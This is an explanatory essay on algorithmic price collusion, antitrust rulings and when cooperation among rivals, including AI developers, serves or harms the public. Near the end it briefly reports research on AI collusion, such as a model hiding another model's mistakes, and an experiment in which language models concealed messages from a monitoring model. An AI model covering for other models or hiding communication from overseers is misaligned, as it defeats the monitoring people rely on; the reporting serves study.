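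The Ninth Circuit held in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) that competing hotels do not restrain trade simply by independently buying licences for software that recommends prices. It added that an agreement among the hotels to follow the recommendations would "undoubtedly" be illegal. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025), the American Antitrust Institute objected to the panel's requiring a causal link between the licences and a restraint of trade. The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take it on April 20, 2026.

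On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reinstated *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a lawsuit against a group of Atlantic City casino-hotels. This was the first time a federal appeals court let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

The outcome depended largely on how the judges read the complaint. The trial judge saw no allegation that the software combined the hotels' confidential data. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the Third Circuit did, because the complaint described the software as processing each hotel's data "along with" similar data from its competitors. MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit accepted that a hotel may have its own reasons to use pricing software, but said the trial judge had paid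 too little attention to the complexity and novelty of the algorithms.

Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) says that the two rulings "arguably" conflict. Other law firms describe them as a split between the courts, but Willkie's caution is justified because the courts ruled on different claims. The Ninth Circuit ruled on separate licences because the plaintiffs had abandoned the claim that the hotels agreed with each other, which is the kind of claim the Third Circuit ruled on. The Third Circuit also decided only that the allegations were plausible, so the plaintiffs still have to prove them.

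A company choosing pricing software should ask whose data goes into it. A hotel has a fairly strong defense if its supplier uses only that hotel's data and public prices, but not if the hotel knowingly sends confidential data to a supplier that uses it to advise competitors.

### Programs that learn independently

Section 1 protects buyers least when each firm runs its own program and the programs reach high prices by themselves, because no manager has made a promise and no supplier connects the firms. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting pricing software unilaterally would not violate competition law in most countries, even if it leads to tacit collusion. Sethi argues that existing law can already be applied to such programs, but this remains a minority position.

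A hub-and-spoke case might be possible in the German petrol market if neighboring stations bought their pricing software from one supplier that pooled their data, but not if they used unrelated programs. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities start with a census of the software stations use.

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms. A firm would be liable for using one whether or not it had communicated with anyone. A program's strategy, unlike a manager's, is in its code, and investigators can test it by feeding the program prices and recording its responses. Harrington suggests three steps for deciding which algorithms to prohibit.

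1. Researchers let learning programs compete in simulated markets until some pairs settle on supracompetitive prices and others on competitive ones.
2. They compare the pricing rules that the two groups have learned, looking for features common in the first and rare in the second. One likely feature is a rule that keeps prices high while a rival does so and punishes the rival for undercutting.
3. They repeat the simulations with such rules prohibited, to check that prices fall and that the programs can still respond to changes in cost and demand.

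The hardest part is defining the prohibited feature. Competitive sellers also lower their prices somewhat when a rival does, so a rule against following price cuts would forbid ordinary competition. Regulators would have to prohibit only responses stronger than current profit can justify, which would require a good estimate of demand.

Newer programs are also harder to test. A neural network's strategy isn't written in any line of code. A program that keeps learning may pass a test and fail the same test months later. For pricing agents built on language models, Bichler and colleagues warn that auditors would have to examine the prompt, the underlying model, and how the firm deploys the agent.

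The proposal would also miss harmful software that never punishes competitors, such as Asker and colleagues' programs, though a regret-based audit could catch those. The proposal might miss Amazon merchants' resetting strategies too, because they work by inviting competitors to follow a price increase. But a prohibition that is too broad could discourage software that helps buyers, such as the programs that lowered rents faster in the recession.

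### New rules in the United States and Europe

McQuade (2025) argues that current antitrust law does not adequately address schemes like RealPage's and that legislatures need to act. California and New York have passed laws that take different approaches.

California's AB 325 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers all industries. It applies to any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. The law bans using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing someone into adopting a price the method recommends. The ban on use and distribution mostly repeats existing law, but a procedural change may matter more. Plaintiffs suing under California's antitrust statute no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the defendants, so more cases should survive a motion to dismiss. If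 two firms' separate programs learn to collude, plaintiffs still have no agreement to allege.

New York's law took effect on December 15, 2025, and covers only residential rents. It prohibits software that collects rents or lease information from two or more landlords, analyzes it and recommends rents or occupancy levels. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations is liable too. Plaintiffs do not have to show that the landlords communicated. Unlike RealPage's federal settlement, the statute makes no exception for public or year-old data. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech.

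European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement, but there must still be some form of contact between them. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system shared by travel agencies had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part, unless they distanced themselves from it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that a firm is responsible for its algorithm as it is for an employee. Neither rule prohibits a firm from independently adapting to its rivals' prices.

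The United Kingdom's rules are similar. An expert panel advised the British government in 2019 that the law might have to change if further evidence showed algorithms tacitly coordinating "of their own accord". Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if such evidence appeared, firms accused of illegal conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. The petrol study is evidence of this kind, but neither idea has led to a general prohibition.

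Governments can also regulate prices directly. In March 2026, when the Iran war pushed up petrol prices, Germany's economics ministry proposed limiting how often stations may raise their prices. Such a rule applies whether or not the stations have agreed on prices. But Siemroth (2026) predicts that the limit would lower prices in the morning and raise them in the evening, which would benefit commuters and the stations and harm the most price-sensitive drivers.

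### Harm without an agreement

Better pricing software can hurt buyers even when firms keep competing. In Harrington's model, a supplier sells competing firms a program that adjusts prices to changes in demand. Competition does not weaken, but prices follow demand more closely, and buyers lose while the industry gains. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) found that some online retailers already use the faster, automatic pricing that raises prices in its model. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022) treats such increases as a harm separate from collusion, and Section 1 does not cover that harm.

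An agreement to fix prices, by contrast, is illegal under the per se rule even if it fails. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone overpaid for one of Topkins's posters. Judges have reason to look at conduct first, because a firm can know whether it has made an agreement, while economists may argue for years about whether a price was too high. But looking only at conduct can lead courts to condemn coordination that helps buyers.

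In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) use simulations and Amazon data to study merchants who compete on price and also bid against each other for advertising. When shoppers compare few products, learning programs can coordinate on lower advertising bids, which cuts the merchants' costs and brings prices below the competitive level. When shoppers compare more products, prices rise above that level, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. If the merchants themselves agreed to hold down their bids, a court would probably treat them as a cartel whether prices rose or fell.

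## What makes coordination between rivals harmful or beneficial?

Experiments on pricing programs show how rivals can limit competition for mutual gain, but not whether anyone else benefits. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, programs responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then returned to high ones. AI developers could sustain a safety agreement with the same strategy. Each would check the others' testing, cut back its own if a rival skipped steps, and resume full testing once the rival did.

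Cartel members punish a cheat by starting a price war, which benefits buyers. But if AI developers punish a cheat on a safety agreement by testing less, the public faces several careless firms instead of one, so the agreement needs other penalties, such as contract damages or bad publicity. Monitoring, retaliation and forgiveness can sustain either arrangement, so a regulator cannot use their presence to distinguish a cartel from a safety agreement.

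The same restraint can protect a shared resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test called GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake or a pasture, or managed industrial pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if they all did. The best of the 15 models sustained the resource in only 54 percent of cases. Agents that succeed limit their output together, as a cartel does.

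Hammond and colleagues use the term AI collusion for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, so it covers much more than keeping prices high. It would include a model helping to hide the mistakes of another model it is supposed to check. They point out that several methods for making AI safe depend on models not cooperating in this way. But their definition doesn't specify what makes cooperation unwanted.

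*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the people cooperation leaves out. Cooperation benefits those who take part but can harm others, as when students share answers in an exam or bidders rig an auction. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate usually benefit society, partly because gains in the ability to threaten tend to cancel out. This gives little reassurance about a pact among three or four firms, because it excludes nearly everyone else.

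Five questions help to judge an arrangement: who it leaves worse off, whether the firms are controlling prices and output or limiting a hazard, whether a less restrictive step would work, whether outsiders can inspect and contest the arrangement, and whether it ends when the danger does. Judging by any one of them gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### A cartel and a delay in the same market

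Suppose buyers purchase 100 − P units a year at price P, and each unit costs 20 to supply. Under competition the price is 20 and buyers purchase 80 units. Their gain, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay, is 80 × 80 / 2 = 3,200 a year. A cartel would charge 60 and sell 40 units. Buyers would then gain 800 and the firms would earn 1,600, so the remaining 800 would go to no one.

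Now suppose the firms compete on price but agree to delay the product's release by half a year to make it safer. Buyers lose half a year's gain, or 1,600. If the delay cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, it prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × H, where H is the harm an accident would do. The delay is worthwhile if H is more than 160,000.

| Arrangement | Net cost | Reduction in accident risk | Worthwhile if harm exceeds |
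|---|---|---|---|
| Half-year delay | 1,600 | 1 percentage point | 160,000 |
| The same delay, then a year at the cartel price | 2,400 | 1 percentage point | 240,000 |
| The same delay, added to joint testing | 1,600 | 0.5 percentage points | 320,000 |

In the second row, the firms use their agreement to charge 60 for the following year as well. Buyers lose another 2,400, of which 1,600 goes to the firms. This adds a net loss of 800 without making anyone safer. If only buyers' losses count, the threshold is 400,000.

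In the third row, joint testing alone lowers the risk to 1.5 percent at negligible cost. The delay then lowers it by only another half a percentage point, so the harm has to be twice as large to justify the delay.

The results depend heavily on the change in risk, which is the number developers know least about. If the delay cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the threshold would be 1.6 million. The example also assumes that buyers never make up the lost half-year.

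### Who bears the cost

A natural place to start is with who pays for the coordination. A cartel profits at its buyers' expense, whereas firms that fund extra testing out of their own profits bear the cost of protecting other people.

But the delay in the example gets a bad result even when it is well worth having. Buyers bear the whole cost of 1,600, and the firms lose nothing because competition had already reduced their profit to zero. Many of the people the delay protects may never buy the product.

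Requiring the firms to compensate buyers would not always solve this. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, describe a result by Schinkel and Tóth on cartels that raise the price of a product and provide a public benefit, such as cleaner air, in return. If buyers differ enough, full compensation is impossible, because those who buy the most of the product value the public benefit least.

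How firms gain from an agreement helps show whether it is harmful or beneficial. Charging the cartel price for a year earns them 1,600 whether or not the product is dangerous, so they would want to do it even if they had made up the danger. If they gain only by avoiding an accident that would ruin them too, their willingness to sign is some evidence that they take the danger seriously.

### Price, output or hazard

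An agreement among rivals to fix a price directly limits competition, while an agreement to test every model for help with biological weapons reduces a hazard. A coordinated pause is harder to classify because it keeps both the product and its dangers off the market. Lower output alone does not show that the pause is harmful. *The Output–Welfare Fallacy* (2022) argues that many kinds of conduct move output and welfare in opposite directions.

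Schinkel and Spiegel provide the most awkward counterexample. In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in making their products more sustainable, which buyers will pay extra for. The firms then choose how much to produce. If they coordinate only on sustainability, they invest less than they would under full competition. If they form a cartel only on output, they invest more. The table gives results calculated from the model for one set of values.*

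| What the firms coordinate | Sustainability level | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 2,482 |
| Sustainability only | 15.2 | 2,177 |
| Output only | 26.7 | 1,896 |

*Demand net of production cost starts at 80, the products are partial substitutes (γ = 0.5), the investment cost parameter r is 2, and each firm keeps the profit on its own product.

A firm that makes its product more sustainable takes customers from its rival. Firms that choose sustainability together take that loss into account, so both invest less in it. An output cartel raises the profit on each sale, which gives firms more reason to improve the product. Buyers are still worst off under the output cartel in this example, but Schinkel and Spiegel show that such a cartel can benefit buyers if the products are close enough substitutes and investment costs are low enough.

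AI developers who jointly decided how much to spend on reliability might similarly spend too little. A regulator should therefore check that an agreement about a hazard sets a minimum and leaves each firm free to exceed it. However, the model covers only benefits that buyers pay for. If the hazard harms people other than the buyers, competing firms may spend very little on preventing it, so an agreement has less spending to reduce.

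### Cartels in harmful products

If a product is harmful, a price cartel can reduce the harm by selling less of it. This is a second-best argument, in which one market failure may partly offset another that remains uncorrected.

James Buchanan used this reasoning in a 1969 article, *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure*, to challenge the standard advice to tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause. He observed that a monopolist already produces too little, as the textbook chapter *Non-Competitive Output Markets* (2023) explains. Suppose each unit in the earlier market does 10 of harm to outsiders, so that the best output is 70. A tax of 10 per unit reduces a competitive industry's output from 80 to 70, but it reduces a monopolist's from 40 to 35, further from the best level.

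If the harm is 40 per unit, the best output is 40, which is what a cartel would choose. In this market, a cartel produces a better outcome than untaxed competition whenever the harm exceeds 20 per unit. An article on the competition-law blog Truth on the Market accepts that a cartel can bring a polluting industry closer to the efficient output, but calls this a second-best solution.

In *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish translation of a lecture, Solow (1974) argued that a monopolist will generally use up oil or minerals more slowly than competing owners would, and so serves the aims of conservationists.

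In *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, Stiglitz (1976) showed that whether a monopolist conserves oil depends on demand and costs. A monopolist can raise today's price only by leaving more oil to sell later. If extraction costs nothing and buyers are always equally sensitive to price, in percentage terms, the monopolist gains nothing by shifting sales and extracts at the competitive rate. The monopolist sells less now if buyers will become more sensitive to price, perhaps because substitutes appear, and would prefer to sell more now if they will become less sensitive. Even when monopoly conserves oil, Stiglitz found it inefficient, because present buyers would gain enough from ending it to compensate later buyers.

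These arguments are a weak basis for allowing cartels. The cartel in the example sells 40 units whether the harm from each unit is zero or 40, so it reaches the right output only by luck. A tax of 40 per unit on competing firms would also reduce sales to 40, but the 1,600 would go to the public instead of the cartel. A cartel also has no reason to make each unit less harmful.

The argument is weaker still for AI, because a dangerous model could cause an accident during testing, before anyone buys access to it. Higher prices would not prevent such an accident, and the prospect of cartel profits would make winning the race more valuable. *Antitrust Beyond Competition* (Hammer, 2000) notes that most judges and scholars would reject second-best defenses of market power even if the economics were sound, although Hammer challenges that consensus.

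### Milder steps and what rivals know in a race

Developers can cooperate without delaying anything. Felstead lists joint safety testing, reporting incidents to each other, exchanging safety methods, sharing computing power for safety work and setting common standards. If one of these achieves most of the risk reduction, adding a pause is much harder to justify, as the threshold of 320,000 shows.

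However, a step that restricts less can be more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams do not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

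Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from making its own AI dangerous. Greater enmity also lowers safety, while a larger μ raises it, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins.

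The table shows the probability of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams take more risks when they know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they can tell when doing so would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win. When every team's capability is public, the leader also takes risks if the second-placed team is close behind.

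However, adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and therefore careless team is then less likely to win. With enmity e = 0.5 and importance of capability μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. When both e and μ are low, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own, though the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

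Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust and possibly agreeing on more safety than each team would choose alone. Their results suggest that developers should tell each other about hazards and safety methods, but not how close they are to the next breakthrough. These two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a test for dangerous capabilities also reveals how capable a model is.

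In the model, there is a single winner, customers do not punish unsafe products, and teams cannot make their own safety depend on what a rival does. These and other simplifications could change the result, so the model is better evidence that sharing information can backfire than of how often that would happen.

### Inspection by outsiders

Cartels usually hide their agreements, so firms that let outsiders examine theirs deserve more trust. Felstead describes a proposal by Alaga and Schuett that would allow this. In one version, each developer separately hires the same auditor to test its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, the auditor tells the other developers, and they pause work on similar models. The auditor's records would show why the developers paused. Outsiders would also need a way to object, since a small company might suspect that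 the leading firms had chosen a test to keep it out of the market.

But secrecy is sometimes necessary. If developers discover that a model can help someone make a weapon, publishing the details could cause the harm they are trying to prevent. So some of the most valuable safety cooperation may be the least open. Openness can also help a cartel, just as public price reports let German petrol stations watch each other's prices. An independent body that sees everything in confidence is often a better inspector than the general public.

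If AI systems do the coordinating, an inspector who reads every exchange between them could still miss an agreement. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which models were tested on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 got a message through undetected 26 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 percent, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it at all.

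### When the danger ends

The members of a cartel want high prices for as long as buyers will pay them, whereas a safety agreement should include conditions for ending it. Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, for example, developers resume work once they have investigated the dangerous capability and met certain safety thresholds.

It matters that a delay ends, because its benefits tend to shrink while its costs continue. In the worked example, a second half-year would cost buyers another 1,600. If it reduced the risk only from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, the harm would have to exceed 640,000 to justify the extra delay.

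Regular review by people who do not profit from continuing an agreement matters more than a fixed end date. Some good agreements should never end, such as a developer's promise not to release detailed instructions for making a pathogen. Catch limits are another example, because overfishing starts again if fishermen drop the limit as soon as the fish recover. American courts have nevertheless found fishermen's associations that limited catches guilty of conspiracy. A short duration also does not make an agreement harmless, since a price cartel that lasts only a year still harms buyers during that year.

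### Competition as a source of safety

All five questions concern agreements, but competition can also make products safer. Dafoe and colleagues note that it encourages effort and reveals information that firms would otherwise keep private. A company whose AI agent deletes users' files will lose customers to a more careful rival. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter makes a similar objection to Armstrong and colleagues' model, arguing that AI systems have to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. Rivals may also try different safety methods, whereas a common standard could spread one mistake to all of them.

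Schinkel and Spiegel's results support this view where buyers can recognize a better product and will pay for it. Askell and colleagues pointed out, however, that customers often cannot judge how safe an AI model is. Competition is therefore likely to reduce the faults that users notice, but it gives developers much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that mostly harms others.

An agreement may also slow careful firms and help careless ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and the weaker team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so it scores 0.7. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75, it scores 0.75 and wins, with a 25 percent chance of disaster. If it promises complete safety, a level of 1, it scores only 0.5, so the weaker team wins and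 the chance of disaster doubles to 50 percent.

This is a practical concern because the leading developers have close followers. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that other companies consistently match the best models about six months later, at a fraction of the cost. They expect this to continue, partly because training methods keep getting more efficient. A six-month pause by the leaders alone could therefore erase their lead.

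In the worked example, the pause cuts the leaders' risk of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Suppose the risk would be 4 percent if a less careful follower took over the market during the pause. The pause would then raise the overall risk if the chance of a takeover were more than one in three. If followers depend on copying the leaders, a takeover would be less likely because the pause would slow them too. If they can advance on their own, the leaders would do better to test more without delaying release, unless the followers also have to stop.

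## How have authorities judged rivals who claimed a public purpose?

Courts and competition authorities have often judged rivals who said that working together served public safety or the environment. They seldom weigh that benefit against the harm to buyers, which was the method used in the worked example of a delayed product. American courts ask whether the agreement restricts competition, and leave it to Congress to decide whether an industry would be safer with less competition. European authorities do weigh some public benefits, under strict conditions.

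### Car makers that held back cleaner technology

In the 1960s, the US government encouraged car makers to develop pollution controls together. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay the controls. TIME reported that the companies were accused of agreeing to delay a part that feeds unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. It became standard on 1963 models, but the department said the companies could have fitted it a year earlier. The department also alleged that they lied when they said new exhaust controls were impossible for 1966 models, and that they limited what they would pay outside companies for patents.

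*In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution MDL No. 31* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1973) recounts the reasons later plaintiffs suggested for why the companies would want to wait. Cleaner exhaust would raise a car's price without attracting buyers. The first company with a working device might win all the government's orders, and a working device might lead to laws requiring one. As long as every company waited, none had to worry about a rival moving first.

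The case never went to trial. In October 1969, after a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, the companies accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce, and admitted nothing. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. Several states and cities had tried to join the case, hoping to force a trial or an admission of liability that would help them claim treble damages. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the judge refused to let them join partly because the companies would not have settled on those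 terms.

The states and cities then sued separately and got nothing. In 1973 the appeals court held that governments could not claim damages because they had suffered no commercial loss, unlike farmers whose harvests had shrunk. Twenty-two states and other plaintiffs also wanted the companies to fit pollution controls to cars already sold. In 1976 the court refused to order this because the plaintiffs had described the harm as "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The plaintiffs had also chosen not to rely on proof of any specific delay, as the trial court noted in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, so no court decided how much smog the alleged agreement had caused.

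The European Commission reached a firmer result against German car makers in July 2021. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a bigger tank lets a car clean more of its exhaust between refills. The Commission found that Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche had colluded illegally from June 2009 to October 2014 (*Case AT.40178*, 2021). It found that they had the technology to clean better than the law required but avoided competing on it. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. DieselNet reports that this removed each company's uncertainty about whether a rival would go beyond the legal minimum.

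The European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million, which covered Audi and Porsche, and BMW about €373 million, for a total of €875 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission*. The law firm Kramer Levin reports that the Commission reduced all the fines by 20 percent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

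The Commission did not object to the companies' standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, their discussions of quality standards or their joint development of dosing software, according to Reed Smith (2021), another law firm. It also dropped a charge about particle filters for lack of evidence. A shared filler neck makes refilling easier and leaves each company free to build a cleaner car, whereas an agreed tank size limits how clean the car will be. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the case was about "how legitimate cooperation went wrong", as quoted in JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021).

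The Commission has since applied the same reasoning to recycling. In April 2025 it fined 15 car makers and their trade association a total of about €458 million, as Bird & Bird's *EU – How could this happen?* (2025) describes. Among other things, the companies had agreed not to advertise how far their cars exceeded the legal minimum for recyclability. These cases fit Schinkel and Spiegel's finding that firms tend to choose a lower level of sustainability when they choose it together.

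### Engineers who said price competition was dangerous

The leading American ruling on safety as a defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices before choosing. The client could then negotiate and, if the talks failed, move on to another engineer.

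The society argued that engineers who won jobs by bidding lowest would put less work into their designs, and that the resulting buildings would cost more to construct and might be dangerous. The trial court condemned the ban without deciding whether any of this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the trial court did not need to decide.

Justice Stevens wrote that the rule of reason, despite its name, considers only an agreement's effect on competition. He also reasoned that the society's defense assumed the ban kept fees up, since the ban could not otherwise have stopped engineers from skimping. He therefore called it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" to defend a restraint on the ground that competition itself threatens safety. In his view, Congress had decided that competition generally improves safety and quality as well as price, and judges could not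 reopen that decision for one industry. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, so he thought an exception for dangerous products would leave the Act with little effect.

Under the ruling, a client may still decide that a low price isn't worth the risk, and an engineer may decide alone not to quote a fee before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the society preferred. The Court saw no contradiction, because one buyer's choice of method does not entitle sellers to impose it on all other buyers. The Court also accepted that ethical rules can regulate and promote competition. The lower court had invited the society to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

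Under a welfare test, the courts would have examined facts that they skipped. Engineering fees were over $2 billion a year, or about 5 percent of construction costs, which implies about $40 billion of construction. If the ban raised fees by 10 percent, clients paid $200 million more. They would have recovered this if better engineering cut construction costs by only half a percent, even without counting accidents. The society's argument was therefore not absurd, although nobody established how much the ban raised fees or reduced construction costs.

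The ban would probably have failed a welfare test anyway, because milder rules were available. In a separate opinion joined by Justice Rehnquist, Justice Blackmun pointed out that the ban applied even when a client gave several engineers complete information about a project. He would have left open whether courts could ever consider benefits other than competition when judging a profession's rules.

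### Dentists who withheld x-rays

Eight years later, the Court used the same reasoning against dentists who refused to send x-rays to insurers. Insurers wanted the x-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate. The Indiana Federation of Dentists forbade its members to supply them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. Insurers there had to pay more to examine patients some other way or give up checking.

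In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an agreement among dentists to withhold x-rays from insurers. The dentists said they were protecting patients, because an insurer relying on x-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that a patient needed. The Court unanimously rejected this defense under the rule of reason, without using the stricter per se rule. It reasoned that rivals could not decide for their customers that information was bad for them.

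The defense also failed on the evidence. The dentists could not identify any patient who had been harmed, and only licensed dentists working for the insurers could recommend refusing a claim. A founder of the federation told colleagues in 1974 that "the name of the game is money". A court applying a welfare test would have reached the same result.

The federation's last argument was that Indiana's policy opposed letting insurers' staff evaluate x-rays. The Court doubted that such a policy existed, but said it would not have protected the federation anyway, because private collusion that serves a state's policy is immune only if the state actively supervises it.

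### A safety vote that steel makers packed

Rivals often write safety standards together, and courts usually judge these standards under the rule of reason because they can help buyers. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what happens when interested firms take over the standard-setting process.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 it was due to vote on allowing plastic tubing for wiring, which was cheaper to install than steel. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel tubing, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, paid more than $100,000 for their expenses, and directed them by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

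The worry that burning plastic would release toxic fumes in tall buildings had some basis. The jury found that Allied Tube had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but still found the company liable and awarded the plastic maker $3.8 million, which was trebled to $11.4 million. The association approved plastic tubing for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

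Allied Tube claimed the protection that antitrust law gives to lobbying, since the code was likely to become law. The Court rejected this defense by seven votes to two. A private standard is implicitly an agreement not to trade in products that fail it, so antitrust law tolerates such standards only when experts judge the merits and when safeguards keep members with a stake in the result from biasing it. Allied Tube could have presented scientific evidence to the association or lobbied governments jointly with the other steel makers, but it could not pack the meeting with its own voters. Justice White objected in dissent that the ruling gave lower courts no clear way to tell lobbying from illegal restraint.

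### Agreements to do more than the law requires

Authorities have been more lenient when rivals commit to more safety or less pollution, though they have not always welcomed such commitments. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut new cars' greenhouse gas emissions faster than the federal government planned to require. The Justice Department then investigated whether the companies had illegally agreed with each other. Makan Delrahim, who led its antitrust division, argued publicly that good ends do not excuse collusion. John Elias, an official in the division, later told Congress that his superiors had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the companies on Twitter.

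The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case, so it set no precedent. The companies had a good defense, because each could deal with California separately and none had promised to sell fewer cars or to go no further than the agreed standard. But the inquiry shows that even an agreement to pollute less can lead to a federal investigation.

For over four decades, the American nuclear industry has gone much further. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but utility executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. A poorly run plant therefore faces pressure and higher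 costs, and no other plant has to become less safe to punish it.

INPO can also press a utility to change its managers. Regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO sharply criticized the owner's leadership, and the top executives soon left.

INPO is poorly suited to running a cartel. It does not set prices or limit how much electricity a plant produces, and a government regulator can inspect plants and close them. When the utilities founded it, most had local monopolies with regulated prices, so there was little competition to restrain. AI developers compete much more directly, so INPO is more useful as a model for inspection than as a guide to how antitrust law would treat them.

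European authorities have written down the conditions for such agreements. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a common sustainability standard is unlikely to break the law if it meets these conditions:

- Its members develop it openly and let any interested competitor take part.
- No firm has to adopt it.
- Members can exceed it.
- Members exchange only the sensitive information that the standard needs.
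- Firms that did not help write it can still use it.
- It does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality and choice, or its members together hold no more than 20 percent of the market.

An agreement that restricts competition can still qualify for an exemption if it brings real benefits that a milder restriction could not achieve, gives buyers a fair share of them, and leaves some competition in place. The Commission counts benefits to the wider public only to the extent that the product's buyers share them. Cleaner air from a more expensive fuel can count, for example, because the drivers who pay for the fuel also breathe the air.

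The UK's Competition and Markets Authority takes a similar approach to most environmental agreements in its Green Agreements Guidance, also from 2023. But for agreements that combat climate change, it counts benefits to all UK consumers. It also lets firms discuss a plan with it informally in advance, and says it will not fine firms that did so if the authority raised no concerns and the firms withheld nothing important.

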